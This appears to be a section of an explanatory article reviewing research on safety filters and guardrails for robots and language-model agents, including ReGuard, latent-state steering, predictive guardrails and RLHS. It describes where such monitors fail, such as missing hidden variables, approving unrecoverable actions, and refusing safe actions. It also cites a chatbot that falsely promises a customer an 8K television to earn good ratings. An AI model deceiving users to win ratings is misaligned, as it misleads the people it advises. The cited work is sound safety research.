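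Neither repair helps if the latent state never contained the relevant fact. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax overheated. With only an ordinary camera, the filter failed in 17 of 20 trials. With an infrared camera as well, it never failed. The ordinary images contained too little information about temperature, so the latent state did too.

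In a second task, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that might be full of rice. A camera could show a spill but not whether the bottle was full beforehand. Using only the camera, the world model estimated the chance of a spill at below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused one. Kim and colleagues partly fixed the wax filter by using infrared data during training and only the ordinary camera afterwards. This made the robot safer but more cautious.

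Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), who are outside the group, prove in *Latent Safety Filters* that a filter can miss a failure when the encoder discards a variable that affects safety. Their example system has two variables, and the encoder keeps only the first. Suppose the first stays at 0, the hidden one doubles every second, and the true safety margin is 1 minus the hidden variable. If the hidden variable starts at 0, the margin stays at 1 forever. If it starts at 0.1, it reaches 1.6 after four seconds and the margin is −0.6. The latent state is the same in both cases, and the world model predicts it perfectly, so a filter that checks for prediction errors finds none. No monitor that uses only the latent states and actions can distinguish the two cases.

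The same paper also describes a more hopeful case, in which the hidden part of the system settles down instead of growing, which limits the harm it can do. A guarantee about the latent state then carries over to the real system after subtracting two margins, one for the world model's errors and one for how much true safety varies among states that the encoder maps to the same latent state. A designer who can bound both can build them into the filter.

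### Can such guarantees reach language models?

Nobody yet knows how to calculate the second margin for a conversation, because doing so requires a formula for the user's true safety. Two children may type the same words while one holds a metal bowl and the other a glass one. The chatbot's latent state is the same in both cases, so any filter that reads it must respond to both children in the same way. It can warn both or ask what the bowl is made of, but it cannot identify which child is in danger.

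Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, describe a statistical guarantee that holds whatever the latent state contains. They use conformal prediction to set a threshold that limits the chance of accepting a dangerous action. If the latent state lacks information about safety, the filter can end up refusing more safe actions. To measure this, they group similar latent states and actions and consider filters that accept or refuse each group as a whole. If 30 of 100 safe actions fall into groups that also contain a dangerous one, such a filter must refuse at least those 30 to reject every dangerous action in the data. In their robot navigation tests, a separate encoder trained only on safety labels reduced this overlap, but an encoder cannot recover information that the camera didn't capture.

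To limit the chance of accepting a dangerous action to 1%, their bound also requires at least 99 recorded examples of such actions, drawn in the same way as those the system will meet. A robotics laboratory can collect these in a simulator. For a chatbot, the examples would be records of advice that led to harm, and they would not represent conversations with users who search for ways around the filter.

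The computation works on language models. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) treats a model's internal encoding of the latest token (a word or part of one) as the state. The failure set contains text that a classifier rates as offensive, and a learned value function predicts whether the reply is heading toward that set. If it is, the filter tries small random changes to the state and keeps the change that gives the highest value.

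Across five open models, the version trained by reinforcement learning made 54% to 85% of otherwise offensive replies acceptable. The classifier that defined failure during training also scored these results, so they may overstate the improvement a human reader would notice. The filtered replies were less closely related to their prompts than those from two earlier steering methods.

On Llama 2, the monitor caught 98% of offensive replies but flagged 25% of harmless ones. On one test set, 14% of Llama 2's replies were offensive. At that rate, about six in ten alarms would be false.

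Karnik and Bansal did not include the user as a player in the game. Their models always output the most likely next token, so each prompt produces one fixed reply, and the filter predicts only whether that reply will become offensive. The advice to microwave a bowl would pass the filter, because the danger comes from what the child does afterwards.

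## Do such filters make language-model agents safer in tests?

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, built a safety filter for language-model agents and trained it on the consequences of actions instead of their wording. Fisac and Bajcsy supervised the work. The filter, ReGuard, is a guardrail, a mechanism that checks a deployed language model's inputs or outputs. The researchers tested it in simulations of steering a car, trimming a shopping cart and advising a driver.

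### When refusing is unsafe

Most guardrails classify a request or a reply as safe or unsafe and block the unsafe ones. This refusal is a kind of fallback policy, and it is safe only where doing nothing is safe. It works when someone asks a chatbot for bomb-making instructions, because nothing gets worse if the chatbot doesn't answer, but it works less well for an agent in the middle of a task. Pandya and colleagues give the example of an AI that refuses to steer a car that is approaching an obstacle at high speed.

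A guardrail also has to act early enough. The simulated car always travels at 10 m/s, receives a steering decision every half second and cannot turn in a circle tighter than 12 m in radius. If an obstacle with a radius of 10 m lies directly ahead, the car must start turning at least 8.4 m before the obstacle's edge to avoid it. A guardrail that checks only whether the next action causes a crash covers just the next 5 m, so it detects the collision too late for steering to prevent it.

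### One model as monitor and fallback policy

ReGuard is a small language model, a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 that the researchers retrained by reinforcement learning. A language model writes by giving every token in its vocabulary a score and choosing among the high-scoring ones. After the retraining, a token's score is an estimate of Q(z, u), the same quantity that the racing filter learned, with a latent state z in place of the car's physical state.

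In the driving task, each action is a single letter: A for right, B for straight and C for left. If their scores are −2, −0.5 and +1, the safety monitor blocks A and B because their scores are negative, and the fallback policy uses the same scores to pick C, which has the highest.

During training, the model reads a text description of the situation and picks an action. A simulator then computes the true safety margin, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge, and the discounted safety equation adjusts the scores. Nobody has to label text as dangerous. For driving, the researchers also included the goal in the equation, so a positive score means the car can reach the end of the track without crashing. This training took 66 hours on one graphics card.

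A language model trained only to raise its safety score easily starts producing gibberish. To counter this, Pandya and colleagues restrict the model to the smallest set of tokens that holds 90% of the original model's probability. They don't use the usual penalty for straying from the original model because it would shift the safety scores, and a negative score would no longer mean danger. When the guardrail has to write whole sentences, they also multiply its safety scores by 38 and add them to the original model's scores. If the original model rates two tokens equally, the one with a safety score 0.1 higher then becomes about 45 times as likely (e^3.8).

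### Driving from a text description

Pandya and colleagues call the driving task a "standard toy problem". The car's state has only three variables, two for position and one for heading, so a filter that sees the true state is easy to train and shows roughly what is achievable. In the first test, each guardrail steered the car by itself throughout:

| Guardrail | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
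| Filter that sees the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 22.8% | 76.8% |

ReGuard came within 8 percentage points of the filter with the true state and succeeded about twice as often as GPT-5. But the comparison with the general-purpose models favored ReGuard, because it had trained on this track, whose two obstacles never move, while the other models had only the prompt. Those models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have surpassed them.

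ReGuard's monitor was less reliable than its steering. The researchers tested whether the monitor correctly approved or rejected each proposed action by checking what happened if the action went ahead and ReGuard's fallback policy then took over. The monitor approved 99% of the actions from which the fallback policy recovered, but it also approved 44% of those from which the policy failed to recover.

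The monitor's judgments about which situations were recoverable closely matched those of the filter with access to the true state. It seems to have predicted what a better driver than ReGuard could do. This matters because the safety proof depends on a monitor that never passes a dangerous action.

### Shielding other agents

ReGuard needs only the description of the situation and the proposed action, so it can protect an agent without access to the agent's weights. Pandya and colleagues put the same trained guardrail around three Llama agents of increasing size. All three reached the goal more often with ReGuard than with any other guardrail tested.

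One competing guardrail was LlamaGuard, Meta's safety classifier, which the researchers rebuilt for driving with 200,000 examples. It had the lowest failure rate, but only because it could stop the simulation. Whenever it predicted that the next action would cause a crash, the run ended and counted as neither a success nor a failure, whereas a real car would have kept moving. The agents reached the goal no more often with LlamaGuard than with no guardrail.

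The researchers then paired LlamaGuard with a proper fallback policy, which had reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it steered from start to finish. The success rate still did not improve substantially, because LlamaGuard checked only the next step and handed over control when it was too late to turn. This is the paper's best evidence for training the monitor and the fallback policy together.

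### Keeping a shopping cart under budget

In the shopping task, an agent reads the text of a web page and must bring a cart's total under $50 before checkout. It can remove at most five items. Suppose the cart holds six items at $20 and four at $5, for a total of $140. Removing five of the $20 items leaves $40. But if the agent removes a $5 item first, the lowest total it can reach is $55, so failure is unavoidable even though that removal lowered the total.

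ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, the same as GPT-4o. The Llama model from which the researchers built it succeeded with five, as did a Llama model eight times its size, so the training made a difference of two carts. Seven successes in eight trials are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 47% to almost 100%, so the result shows little more than that the method can run on a web page. The paper's abstract describes agents kept clear of catastrophes "from collisions to bankruptcy", but "bankruptcy" here means only a cart that costs more than $50.

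### Advising a driver

In the third simulation, the guardrail could only give advice. Another language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, played a human driver. One version had no particular character, while the other followed advice only if it sounded very urgent and otherwise deliberately chose a different maneuver.

As a shield, ReGuard spoke up only when its monitor gave the driver's intended move a low score:

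| Simulated driver | Success alone | Success with ReGuard | Failure alone | Failure with ReGuard | Share of steps with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No particular character | 44.9% | 64.2% | 54.7% | 25.4% | 62.1% |
| Heeds only urgent advice | 26.4% | 41.6% | 67.8% | 57.1% | 72.4% |

The researchers had computed the correct maneuver with the filter that has access to the true state and put it in the guardrail's prompt. For the second driver, they also wrote in the prompt that only urgency would work. ReGuard still had to decide when to speak and how to phrase the advice, but not what the driver should do.

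A separate test, with advice at every step, measured the effect of the safety training. The first driver succeeded in 84.9% of runs with ReGuard and 82.4% with the original Llama model, which received the same answers. The training helped more with the driver who needed urgency, raising success from 42.9% to 53.3%. In one run, ReGuard stressed the danger of the obstacle and put its suggested maneuver in capital letters, but a real driver may stop listening if every correction is presented as urgent.

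### How the method differs from the theory

Bajcsy and Fisac's 2024 theory puts a virtual adversary in the user's place, while ReGuard's training uses a fixed language model with fixed instructions. The training equation assumes the AI takes its best action and averages over what might happen next. A guardrail trained this way may depend on how that simulated user behaves. Fisac's robot filters did far worse against an adversary trained to beat them than against random disturbances, and Pandya and colleagues did not test ReGuard against such an adversary.

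ReGuard improves on the theory in one respect, because it learns from failures that the simulator records, whether or not the text reveals them, while Theorem 1 covers only failures that the AI recognizes. This helps only where a reliable simulator exists, and Pandya and colleagues concede that many tasks for agents lack one. Their driving task also avoids the problem of missing information, since the text gives the car's position, its heading and the distances to the obstacles to two decimal places. In the microwave example, the child never mentions what the bowl is made of.

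Each guardrail also enforces a single safety rule, fixed during training, so it cannot adapt to a user with different needs. Pandya and colleagues give no formal guarantee, but they suggest that a tester could use conformal prediction to bound the failure rate afterwards. For the driving guardrail, a valid bound would be at least about one failure in five.

### Warnings from a model's internal states

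ReGuard reads text, but the filter that Karnik and Bansal developed independently at Stanford reads the internal state of the model it protects, so it can raise an alarm before the offensive words appear. Averaged over the test sets, it flagged offensive replies 7 to 12 tokens after they began, depending on the model. Karnik and Bansal put the average warning at 7 to 10 tokens.

Unlike ReGuard's, their value function predicts only the worst text the model will produce if nobody intervenes, not whether an intervention could still help. The filter also has no learned fallback policy, only its random search. In one example, Llama 2 had to continue the words "Regardless of your current feelings, how would". The filtered reply asked how the reader would feel in the shoes of "a 5000mm snowstorm", which is inoffensive but makes little sense.

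Most replies in the tests were harmless to begin with, so the overall gains were modest. The share of acceptable replies rose from 90.1% to 95.9% for Llama 2, but only from 98.1% to 98.3% for gpt-oss-20b, the newest of the five models. *BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) replaces the random search with a formula based on learned control barrier functions. Its guarantees hold only if those functions capture the intended meaning of safety.

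### Prediction with newer agents

Tests on newer models give a mixed picture of guardrails that predict consequences. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, asked a language model to predict the outcome of each action an agent proposed. If the prediction was bad, the guardrail blocked the action and the agent had to propose another. The table shows each agent's results without and with this guardrail, in digital office work and in simulated household tasks:

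| Agent | Safety score, digital | Task completion, digital | Confirmed safe success, household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

The guardrail raised every safety score in the digital tasks, but only Gemini clearly improved in the household ones. With it, the agents used about six times as many tokens in the digital tasks and three times as many in the household tasks. Some of the smaller differences may be noise. In another version of the test, agents could choose whether to consult the predictor. GPT-5.6-Terra never consulted it in the household tasks, yet its safe success rate was 5.5 points lower than when no predictor was available.

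Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the content of the predictions mattered. When they gave the Qwen agent irrelevant text in place of the real predictions, its safety score rose by another 3.5 points and its task completion fell by 10.5 points. With inverted predictions, its safety score reached 90.1 and its task completion dropped to 13.7. Part of the measured safety seems to come from agents completing fewer tasks.

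The researchers gave the agent accurate single-step predictions by running its proposed actions in a copy of the environment, but violations still occurred later in the tasks. Predictions further ahead, which a safety filter needs most, were often much worse at catching violations than predictions about the next action. ReGuard might do better, since it learns from outcomes over many steps and substitutes its own action, but Zhao and colleagues did not test it.

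Sending an action back for revision may work better when the danger comes from an attack. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the agent the guardrail's written objections so that it can discard a malicious instruction and continue with the user's task. They report an average attack success rate of 10.42% on two benchmarks, and that their method balanced safety and usefulness better than the other guardrails they compared.

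### Training on consequences

Fisac's group has also used simulated consequences to train the chatbot itself. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) addresses a weakness in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce replies that people rate highly. People usually rate advice before they have acted on it, so the rating depends on what they expect to happen, and the chatbot's reply shapes that expectation. For example, a chatbot that falsely promises a customer an 8K television can earn a good rating if the customer rates the reply before seeing the television.

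In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a language model simulates the user's decision and its outcome before the evaluator rates the advice. The simulation can be wrong, but the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating as long as the simulation does not use the chatbot's claims to determine the outcome.

The main test was a simulated shop in which only the chatbot could see the product details. A purchase that failed to meet the buyer's requirement scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable purchase scored the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid, so paying $800 when $600 would have been enough scored 0.75. Liang and colleagues trained two versions of Llama 3, one on immediate ratings and one on ratings given after a simulated outcome, and recruited 200 people to shop with them:

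| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings barely distinguished the two chatbots, although one led people into much worse purchases. This supports the premise behind ReGuard, that feedback should follow consequences. But the shop was an easy case, because a single fact settled whether the advice had been good and the shoppers learned it at once. The ratings used in training came from another language model, and RLHS has no monitor to stop bad advice once the chatbot is in use. Even with the better chatbot, the regret rate was almost one in four.
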